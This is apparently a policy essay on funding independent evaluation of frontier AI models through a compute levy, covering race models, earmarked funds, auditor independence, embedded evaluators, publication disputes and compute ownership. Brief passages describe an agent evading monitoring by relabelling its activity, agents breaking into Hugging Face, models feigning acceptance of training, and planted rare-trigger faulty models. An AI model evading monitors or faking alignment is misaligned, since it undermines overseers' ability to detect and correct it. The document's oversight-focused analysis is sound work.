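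Nobody knows which side of the line real systems are on. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, but that research doesn't measure how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable. They solved their model on a computer for many sets of values, so their results are patterns across those cases rather than proofs. The model also covers only a single round, with compute as the only input and a fixed set of competing developers.

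The uncertainty about θ hardly matters for a charge that funds evaluation. The 5-cent fee would reduce compute use by about 0.7 percent after five years. That would change a 90 percent chance of safety to about 90.02 percent if θ is 1.5, or about 89.98 percent if θ is 0.5. Neither supporters nor opponents can claim that the higher price would change safety much, and what evaluators do with the money should matter far more.

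Larger price differences between developers have less predictable effects. In the model, a huge discount for one developer leads to a safe outcome, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer has no need to cut corners. This assumes a fixed prize, so the favoured developer gains nothing from improving performance further once it is sure to win. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, a modest discount for the weaker developer can do harm by making the race closer and tempting both to cut corners. Helping the more productive developer is then usually better, though at high values of θ it is best to help neither.

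Even a discount for the more cautious developer can backfire. If that developer is cautious because it believes a disaster would be worse, the discount may lead its rival to take extra risks to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for them. If it is cautious because it believes safety is hard to achieve, the discount works reliably only when the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. These results are a reason not to use the charge to favour particular developers, for instance by exempting one with a good reputation.

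Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that price changes alone don't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. (The "safety tax" is the performance a developer gives up to make its system safe, not a tax paid to a government.) *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises a follow-up by the same three researchers, which compares three alternatives: a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research, a subsidy for developers that an auditor certifies as safe enough, and a penalty for developers that fail the audit.

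The safety-only subsidy, the certified subsidy and the penalty all increase safety more than a discount that developers can use as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can be considerably cheaper and more effective than the safety-only subsidy. One likely reason is that a developer given 1 million accelerator-hours for safety can move some of its own hours from safety to performance. Certification limits this because the auditor looks at how safe the developer will be after it receives the subsidy. Developers might want penalties, since each could then be careful without losing to a reckless rival.

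*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a compatible result by modeling ordinary customers instead of a race. Companies that build products on an AI model pay more for a safer one, which gives its developer a reason to invest in safety. Audits with fines increase that investment without public money, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but the public pays for them. Audits still need funding, which a compute charge could provide.

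Two other results suggest that evaluation itself could ease a race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two competing companies to keep to a slower pace. Earlier work that Jensen and colleagues cite finds that revealing developers' capabilities usually reduces risk, except when the race is so intense that cutting corners nearly guarantees winning. These results are also theoretical, but they concern information that evaluators would produce, whereas a charge this small barely changes the price of compute.

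### A fixed percentage or a rate reset every year

A legislature could set the rate once and let the income follow the industry. At 0.068 percent of the four companies' capital spending, the fund would receive about $500 million in 2026. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud and technology companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same rate would then raise close to $800 million, whether or not there was more to test. (The bank's estimate may cover more than four companies.)

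The income could also fall quickly. Finance.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. If investors lost patience and spending halved, the fund's income would halve too.

A charge set as a percentage of rental prices would be even more erratic. Rents for the H100 and B200 fell about 23 percent below their January level in early 2026, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). By the autumn, renting a B200 cost 120 percent more than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Both reports use data from the compute-trading platform Ornn, relayed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, though their figures for the year's increase differ somewhat. If all rents had moved like the B200's, revenue from a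 charge meant to raise $500 million a year would have risen from an annual pace of about $385 million to $1.1 billion within months. A fee in cents per hour avoids these swings because it depends only on use.

As with Virginia's tax, a fixed rate also gives those it funds a financial interest in growth. Suppose evaluators find a serious flaw, and the developer abandons a training programme that would have used a billion accelerator-hours. At 5 cents an hour, the fund would lose $50 million. The people who manage the evaluators' budget will think about that loss, though the evaluators themselves may never do so.

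Resetting the rate each year, which is a form of cost recovery, removes most of this interest. The formula is:

next year's rate = (approved budget + last year's shortfall − last year's surplus) / expected base

Suppose officials set a rate of 0.0685 percent for 2026, expecting $730 billion of spending, but companies spend only $700 billion. The fund collects $479.5 million, which is $20.5 million short of its $500 million budget. If the budget stays the same and officials expect $1,163 billion of spending in 2027, they add the shortfall to the budget and divide $520.5 million by $1,163 billion to get a new rate of 0.045 percent. Companies know the rate before the year begins, and a bad forecast only delays some of the fund's income, which a modest reserve can cover.

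The same formula works for accelerator-hours. The fund eventually recovers the $50 million lost to the abandoned training programme by adding it to the following year's bill for all developers. But somebody still has to approve the budget, and doing so annually would give companies and politicians a chance each year to punish an unwelcome finding. A legislature could reduce that risk by approving the budget for several years at a time, with only the rate recalculated each year.

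A yearly reset also raises the rate in a slump, when companies can least afford it, though at these levels they could bear it for a long time. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, roughly a third of what they plan to spend in 2026. If spending fell back to that level, the rate would have to rise to 0.2 percent to raise $500 million. A legislature could make 0.2 percent the legal maximum, which would limit the charge to companies and still fund the whole budget unless spending fell below its 2024 level.

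## Passing the money to evaluators without compromising them

Keeping evaluators independent requires rules for every step between collecting the charge and publishing a report. A legislature can spend the money on something else, a president can replace the people who hold it, and a developer that can't choose its evaluator may still control what the evaluator publishes.

### Keeping the money for evaluation

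American agencies must pay the money they collect into the Treasury unless a law allows otherwise. The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, which is a law permitting the expense. Without an earmark, evaluators would therefore have to ask Congress for money every year, as CAISI does now.

A weak earmark can have a similar result. American importers pay a harbour maintenance tax of 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo, and the revenue goes into a trust fund for work such as dredging. For years Congress appropriated less than the tax raised, and by the end of the 2010s the fund held about $9 billion that ports couldn't use. An evaluation fund needs a permanent appropriation as well as its own account, so that its administrator can spend the money without a yearly vote.

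In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a standing arrangement of this kind, the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by seven votes to two. The bureau can draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal maximum, without asking Congress. But in February 2025 an acting director appointed by the new president requested no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress nearly halved the maximum. A compute law could transfer the approved budget automatically, so that no official could cut off evaluators' funding by failing to request it, though a later Congress could still change the law.

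Britain's gambling industry has moved from donations to an earmarked levy. Licences used to require gambling companies to donate to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but set no minimum amount. Since April 2025, companies have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings. The government expected this to raise about £100 million a year. The law restricts the money to gambling harm, and the government gives half to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research, with a different public body in charge of each. Parliament authorised the levy in 2005, so for almost 20 years the work depended on the industry's goodwill even though the government could have imposed a levy.

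A designer can also keep the money outside the government. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, the board's fees aren't public money, so Congress doesn't vote on them. Meta uses a trust to finance its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust began with $130 million for six years, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take its money back, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

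A levy would remove that dependence because the law would require the next payment. The two devices could work together, with a trust holding one year's budget in advance so that evaluators could keep working if a political dispute stopped collection.

### Evidence that payment changes findings

The best evidence that auditors' findings depend on who hires and pays them comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution.

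Auditors and plants said that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. Yet the rules already looked strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

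The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, according to 3ie, which funds studies of development programmes. The other plants kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of measurement and a modest profit.
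- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to those from the backchecks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut the rate by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. Pollution from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

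Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so their experiment doesn't show how much central payment would have achieved alone. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The old system's failure suggests that limiting how long an auditor can serve a client does little if the client still chooses and pays the next one.

Studies of credit ratings point the same way, although none is an experiment. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Some other change in 1974 could have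 caused the rise, but the timing is hard to explain without the fees.

Duflo and colleagues cite two more studies. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team rated complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

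Drug companies can't shop for a lenient regulator, because only the FDA can approve a drug for sale in the United States. Their fees get them faster decisions, since the FDA agreed to deadlines for its reviews as part of the fee system. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those drugs were more likely to need severe warnings or leave the market.

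Speed had benefits too. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approvals under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took at most about 56,000. An AI evaluation fund could likewise promise developers an answer within, say, 20 business days in return for their money. Evaluators who ran out of time would then feel pressure to pass the model, so it would be safer to let them report that they hadn't finished.

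### From the fund to a finished evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system with two of Gujarat's main features, central payment and assignment by someone other than the client. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as evaluators and for which kinds of work. The fund's administrator would be run separately, and neither companies nor evaluators could help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

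When a developer's new model needs an evaluation, qualified evaluators send the administrator plans that set out the question, the version of the model, the methods and the access they need. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, and compares prices only among the rest. If several evaluators still qualify, the committee chooses among them by rotation or competition. Committee members serve fixed terms and withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. The developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.

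The administrator pays by milestone. For an evaluation costing $8.5 million, as in the high case of the worked budget, it might pay $3 million when the evaluator finishes collecting data, $3 million when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and $2.5 million for the final assessment. The evaluator earns the same whether the model passes or fails, and it earns nothing extra for finding more faults. Before releasing the money, the administrator checks only that certified staff did the work and that they followed their plan or justified any changes. Kalkar and colleagues would not show the administrator the findings, because knowing them might affect its impartiality.

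Paying by milestone could unintentionally let developers punish evaluators. If a developer refused access halfway through, the evaluator couldn't finish collecting data and might lose $8.5 million in income. Kalkar and colleagues would accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so the contract should treat a documented refusal of access as the end of data collection.

The administrator would divide its money among five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues don't say how much each would receive. The table sorts the $495.1 million high-case budget into their categories, assuming that half of the $60 million for permanent staff goes to research on methods, a tenth to public reporting and the rest to administration.

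| Account | What it would pay for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Full evaluations, laboratory studies, secure facilities | $210m |
| Protected reserve | Retests, replication, incident response | $167.5m |
| Shared methods and new entrants | New tests, human baselines, research, training, grants to new evaluators | $87.6m |
| Public reporting | Collecting and publishing findings across evaluations | $6m |
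| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, audits, appeals | $24m |

Separate accounts make it harder for officials to quietly cancel grants to new evaluators when they need money for an emergency. The officials who award those grants would not also qualify evaluators or award contracts. Otherwise, an evaluator might hesitate to challenge an official who could both refuse it a grant and take away its licence.

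Koivula and Tlaie agree that a fund should choose and pay the evaluators, but their plan gives the industry a larger role. It is inspired by TÜV, the German inspection organisations that began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would define who qualifies as an evaluator.

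Their plan could start sooner because it needs no new law, but companies would help write the rules for their own examiners. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after a set period, which should work better than it did in Gujarat because the company wouldn't choose the next evaluator. A mandatory fund should copy their proposal for a confidential channel where evaluators can report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

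### What is harder with AI

Random assignment works best when there are many similar evaluators. Suppose the fund has four qualified evaluators for ten developers, each of which needs two evaluations a year. A developer would meet each evaluator about once every two years, so they would soon know one another. A lottery would still remove the main reward for leniency, because evaluators wouldn't get more work by writing favorable reports. But a lottery is impossible if only one evaluator can test a model's ability to help design a pathogen.

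Checking an AI evaluation is also harder than measuring smoke a second time. Two competent teams can get different results because one wrote better prompts or gave the model more tokens, and AISI's experiments showed how much the number of tokens can matter. People may also disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence was open to several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

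The fund could still afford backchecks from its $82.5 million general reserve. Repeating 20 percent of the high case's 20 full evaluations would mean four extra ones, costing $34 million. Checkers would have to use the same model version and token allowance as the original evaluators, and any difference in results should be discussed before anyone loses money over it. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching the checker, as Gujarat's auditors did, they might leave out an unusual finding that the checker was likely to miss.

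Planted faults would be a better test of honesty and skill. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest hiding proficiency tests in evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. For AI, the fund could commission a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances and mix it in with the real ones. This would show whether an evaluator could find a known fault, but not whether it could find a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

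Gujarat's plants cleaned up because a regulator could fine or close them. Central payment can produce a more honest report about an AI model, but the developer may change nothing unless customers, insurers or a public authority act on the report.

### Paying for evaluators inside the company

While legislators consider pooled funds, developers are making their own arrangements. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that some important faults are very hard to find any other way. During METR's three-week test at Anthropic in March, for example, its researcher found that the monitoring software covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming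 tool. By changing one setting, an agent could relabel its activity and avoid the monitors altogether.

Short visits also have limits. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment by teams with the same access as the company's own risk assessors. A developer that refused a request for information would have to explain why. Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee, then to the board, and eventually to the government if nobody dealt with them.

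Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, or four-fifths of the reference budget for the whole industry, although Accenture will also work with other developers. The largest developers clearly have enough money to pay for evaluation.

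Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would fail one of the tests in a public letter that more than 100 researchers signed on the day of the announcement. They wrote that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with frontier companies, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture's existing business with Anthropic includes a dedicated group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A harsh report could damage a partnership worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation.

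An evaluation fund should consider how much a client matters to the people doing the work, as well as to their firm. Anthropic could argue that Accenture is too large to depend on it, since $200 million a year would be only 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the $52 million that Enron paid Arthur Andersen in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, was also less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and losing Enron would still have been a disaster for the partners who handled the account.

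### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have some good reasons to want to choose their own evaluators. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models well, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for people who understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to accept its training. A committee could easily pick a firm that submits an excellent application but lacks this experience. Choosing directly is also quicker. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture itself because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

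Trade secrets are a stronger reason, because an evaluator who works inside one company this year could work inside its rival next year. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban covered whole organisations, four evaluators could not serve ten developers continuously. Applying it to individuals would be more practical. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate from colleagues who work with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

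A single fund could also make the same mistake everywhere. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers couldn't be sued for harm customers caused by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods, so one body's bad approach wouldn't affect every developer.

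Competition is risky because developers may prefer the body that asks the least of them. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but competition among credit rating agencies before 2008 did not stop banks from shopping for good ratings. A fund could keep much of the benefit of Ball's plan by hiring evaluators with different methods and assigning them to developers itself.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. In the United States, national banks fund their regulator through assessments, the regulator chooses the examiners, and a bank can't replace one with a consulting firm it prefers. This arrangement is therefore closer to a pooled fund than to Anthropic's deal with Accenture. It also suggests that outsiders a company didn't choose can still protect its secrets.

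### Who may publish

METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, so the work is a useful test of whether separate funding is enough to keep an evaluator independent. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, desks and access to internal systems, but customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove information in narrowly defined categories, and that METR can publicly challenge any removal.

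Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, although Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review. An evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to please the company, even if the company never pays it. A pooled fund could remove this incentive only if the law gave every assigned evaluator the same right to publish.

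Disputes about publication began almost as soon as the companies made their promises. Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. On 5 October, according to the people who spoke to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and its position seems to have softened within days. OpenAI said it wanted to remove only confidential information and wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

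Removing secrets from a report can be hard to separate from editing it. OpenAI removed private information from the report on the Hugging Face break-in before it was published, but also changed its structure, tone and emphasis, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main findings survived, but a reader would have had no way to compare the two versions.

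In November METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment began before the embedded arrangement, under terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

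Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision. He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is serious, but it comes from the company whose pace the report describes, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing the evidence.

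Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the oversight body would receive every report in full, and so would a regulator or court if the developer had to fix something. An arbitration authority would settle disputes about access, and a panel of other evaluators would examine disputed findings. Companies that use a model would learn what matters for their own use of it. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.

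Charnock and colleagues want the public to receive more information, through detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would say whether the removed information affected their conclusions. The two plans would work well together. Evaluators could publish reports under these rules, while the oversight body read the complete versions and checked that every removal was justified.

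### Dangers a pooled fund leaves

Government officials could abuse the fund by ordering extra tests of models from developers they dislike, or by assigning lenient evaluators to developers they favour. They would have few chances to do this if the law required two evaluations a year of every model above a threshold and the fund chose evaluators by lot.

Protecting the people in charge is harder. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made PCAOB members unusually difficult to remove, and in 2021 the SEC dismissed the board's chair. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the oversight body could be a private organisation, like the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. That would give the president less power over it. But a public agency would probably still have to approve the levy, so politicians would keep some control over the money.

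Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid offending the company now, whoever pays their salary. Evaluators who used to work for a developer may still hold shares they can't yet sell, as Koivula and Tlaie point out. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their close family own shares in it. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before joining a developer would help, but fewer people would become evaluators if that year were unpaid. If a tenth of the roughly 400 staff in the high case left for developers every year, paying them all while they waited would cost at most $24 million.

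Many evaluators and developers know one another socially and worry about the same dangers, so they can share assumptions even when they work for different employers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could become a "monoculture". According to AFP, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, even though METR refuses AI companies' money. A pooled fund could make the problem worse if it qualified only people who resemble those already in the field. Grants to newcomers would help, as would sending some backchecks to a team with a different background.

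Whoever controls the only large fund also decides which dangers get attention. Kalkar and colleagues worry that American laws concentrate on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms, such as a tool that works badly for disabled people. Others would reasonably want to spend scarce money on the worst risks. One proposal would have legislators define the risks that need testing and leave the testing to evaluators. That makes the choice public, but a new danger could go untested until legislators noticed it.

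The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, offers a partial answer. Its money comes from both the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, whose interests often conflict. One committee oversees the research, and another, independent of the first and of the sponsors, reviews the results. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles to early death. Industry critics had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them, even though manufacturers had helped pay for it. An AI fund could also use separate committees to oversee evaluations and review the results, and could take some public money alongside the companies' payments. The institute's job is easier than an AI evaluator's in one respect, because it doesn't pass or fail any one company's product.

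Evaluators would also be safer if they had another source of money. Britain's gambling levy shifted responsibility for treatment and prevention to public bodies, and GambleAware, the charity that had commissioned much of that work, decided to close by March 2026. If philanthropists similarly stopped paying for AI evaluation once a compute charge existed, an evaluator whose proposal the fund rejected might have no other funder.

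## Who can build and who can test frontier models

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. They would pay most of a compute charge, directly or through their customers. Evaluators and new developers often have to rent chips from them. Besides money, an evaluation fund therefore has to consider whether evaluators can get the machines and models they need, and whether the charge would make it harder for anyone else to build a frontier model.

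### Who owns and who uses the compute

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

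Chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it. It also counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used in December 2025. The last column of the table below divides the $500 million reference budget among them in proportion to that compute.

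| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90 percent interval | Share of a $500m budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25m–2.19m | $142m |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01m–2.55m | $129m |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84m–1.72m | $97m |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61m–1.64m | $81m |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 0.55m–0.70m | $50m |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier AI and their other work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, leaving out the leading Chinese ones.

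By these estimates, the five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them, which would provide 53.7 billion accelerator-hours if they ran all year. Raising $500 million from those hours would require a charge of 0.93 cents an hour, or about a third of 1 percent of October's $2.74 rental price. Even if every estimate were at the bottom of its range, the rate would be only 1.3 cents. The 5-cent fee, at which the critics' case was strongest, now looks unlikely unless the law excludes idle hours and the chips are idle most of the time, or much of the computing takes place where the law doesn't apply.

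The five developers used about a third of the world's AI compute, based on the total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Banks, advertisers, smaller AI companies and the cloud companies' own products used much of the rest, and a charge on frontier developers alone would exempt that use.

H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak speed, would be a convenient way to weight chips for the charge. But they favour some chips over others because they ignore memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model runs as an agent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by peak speed grew 2.6-fold. A charge based on peak speed would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

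### Compute by country and by type of owner

Epoch's customs-based estimates suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying Epoch's figures, puts the American share of new compute at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older survey of large computing clusters, gave the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent. It notes that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it, since customers can rent machines in another country.

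The figures for China are the least certain. Epoch AI's ownership data give Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, but leave out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. It got similar results from two independent methods, counting chips and working back from the compute required for Chinese models, but claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds.

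Private companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters grew by 1.8 times a year, and private ones by 2.7 times. Governments have responded with more projects of their own. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts more government-backed computing projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, though the new projects may not have working machines for some time.

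### How much compute a test requires

An evaluator needs far less compute than a developer but may need a lot of it at once. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because anyone can download it, while the sizes of most closed frontier models are secret.

The model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an evaluator needs at least 11 linked chips just to load the model. A compressed version with one byte per parameter fits on a standard eight-chip server, but compression can slightly change how a model behaves.

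The low case of the worked budget allows 30 billion tokens per evaluation. At about two operations per parameter per token, the evaluation takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. If the chips achieve 20 percent of their peak speed, that is about 34,000 H100-hours, which would cost $92,000 at $2.74 an hour. The evaluator needs 50 chips running day and night to finish in four weeks. The high case allows 500 billion tokens, which would take about 840 chips for four weeks and cost $1.5 million.

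Evaluators may also want to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can show whether someone could easily remove the model's refusal to help with a weapon, or whether the model has been hiding an ability. Fine-tuning Llama on 100 million tokens takes about 170 H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, which costs less than $500. The obstacle is memory. Adjusting every parameter typically requires about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes in total, which would fill 81 H100s. Those chips could finish in about two hours, but a cloud company with a queue of long-term customers may not rent out 81 linked chips for an afternoon. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need far fewer chips and are often good enough.

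Repeating someone else's test takes about as much compute as the original. The second team also needs the same version of the model, the same prompts and the same software. Evaluators don't have enough compute to repeat the model's training, which took nearly 31 million H100-hours for Llama, according to Meta's model card. If an evaluator suspects that a step in training caused a fault, it can usually check only by training much smaller models.

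### What money can't buy

An evaluator with $10 million can buy tokens from a developer at the public price, but it can't run a closed model on its own chips because the developer doesn't sell the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware could run the model without safeguards, and a single leak could end the developer's lead over its rivals, a risk that no evaluator could afford to pay the developer to take.

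Logs show how a model behaves in real use, but they are hard to buy because they also contain customers' private data and details of the developer's research. An unreleased model has no public price. Evaluators can buy tokens after release, but by then the developer has already decided that the model is safe enough to release.

The public version may also be a poor substitute for the one an evaluator needs. Filters block many dangerous requests, so a test can show that the filters work without showing what the model could do if someone got past them. The developer can also replace the model halfway through a study, or close the account of a researcher who asks too many alarming questions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that calls for a legal safe harbour for researchers who probe models in good faith, because they now risk losing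 access or facing legal threats.

Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard for independent evaluations, evaluators must have at least open-ended access to query the model, and preferably access to its internals. A fund can pay for the secure rooms and isolated machines that make this access safer, but a statute or lease condition has to require developers to grant it. For example, an evaluator could then fine-tune a closed model on the developer's premises without taking the weights away.

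### Public computing programmes

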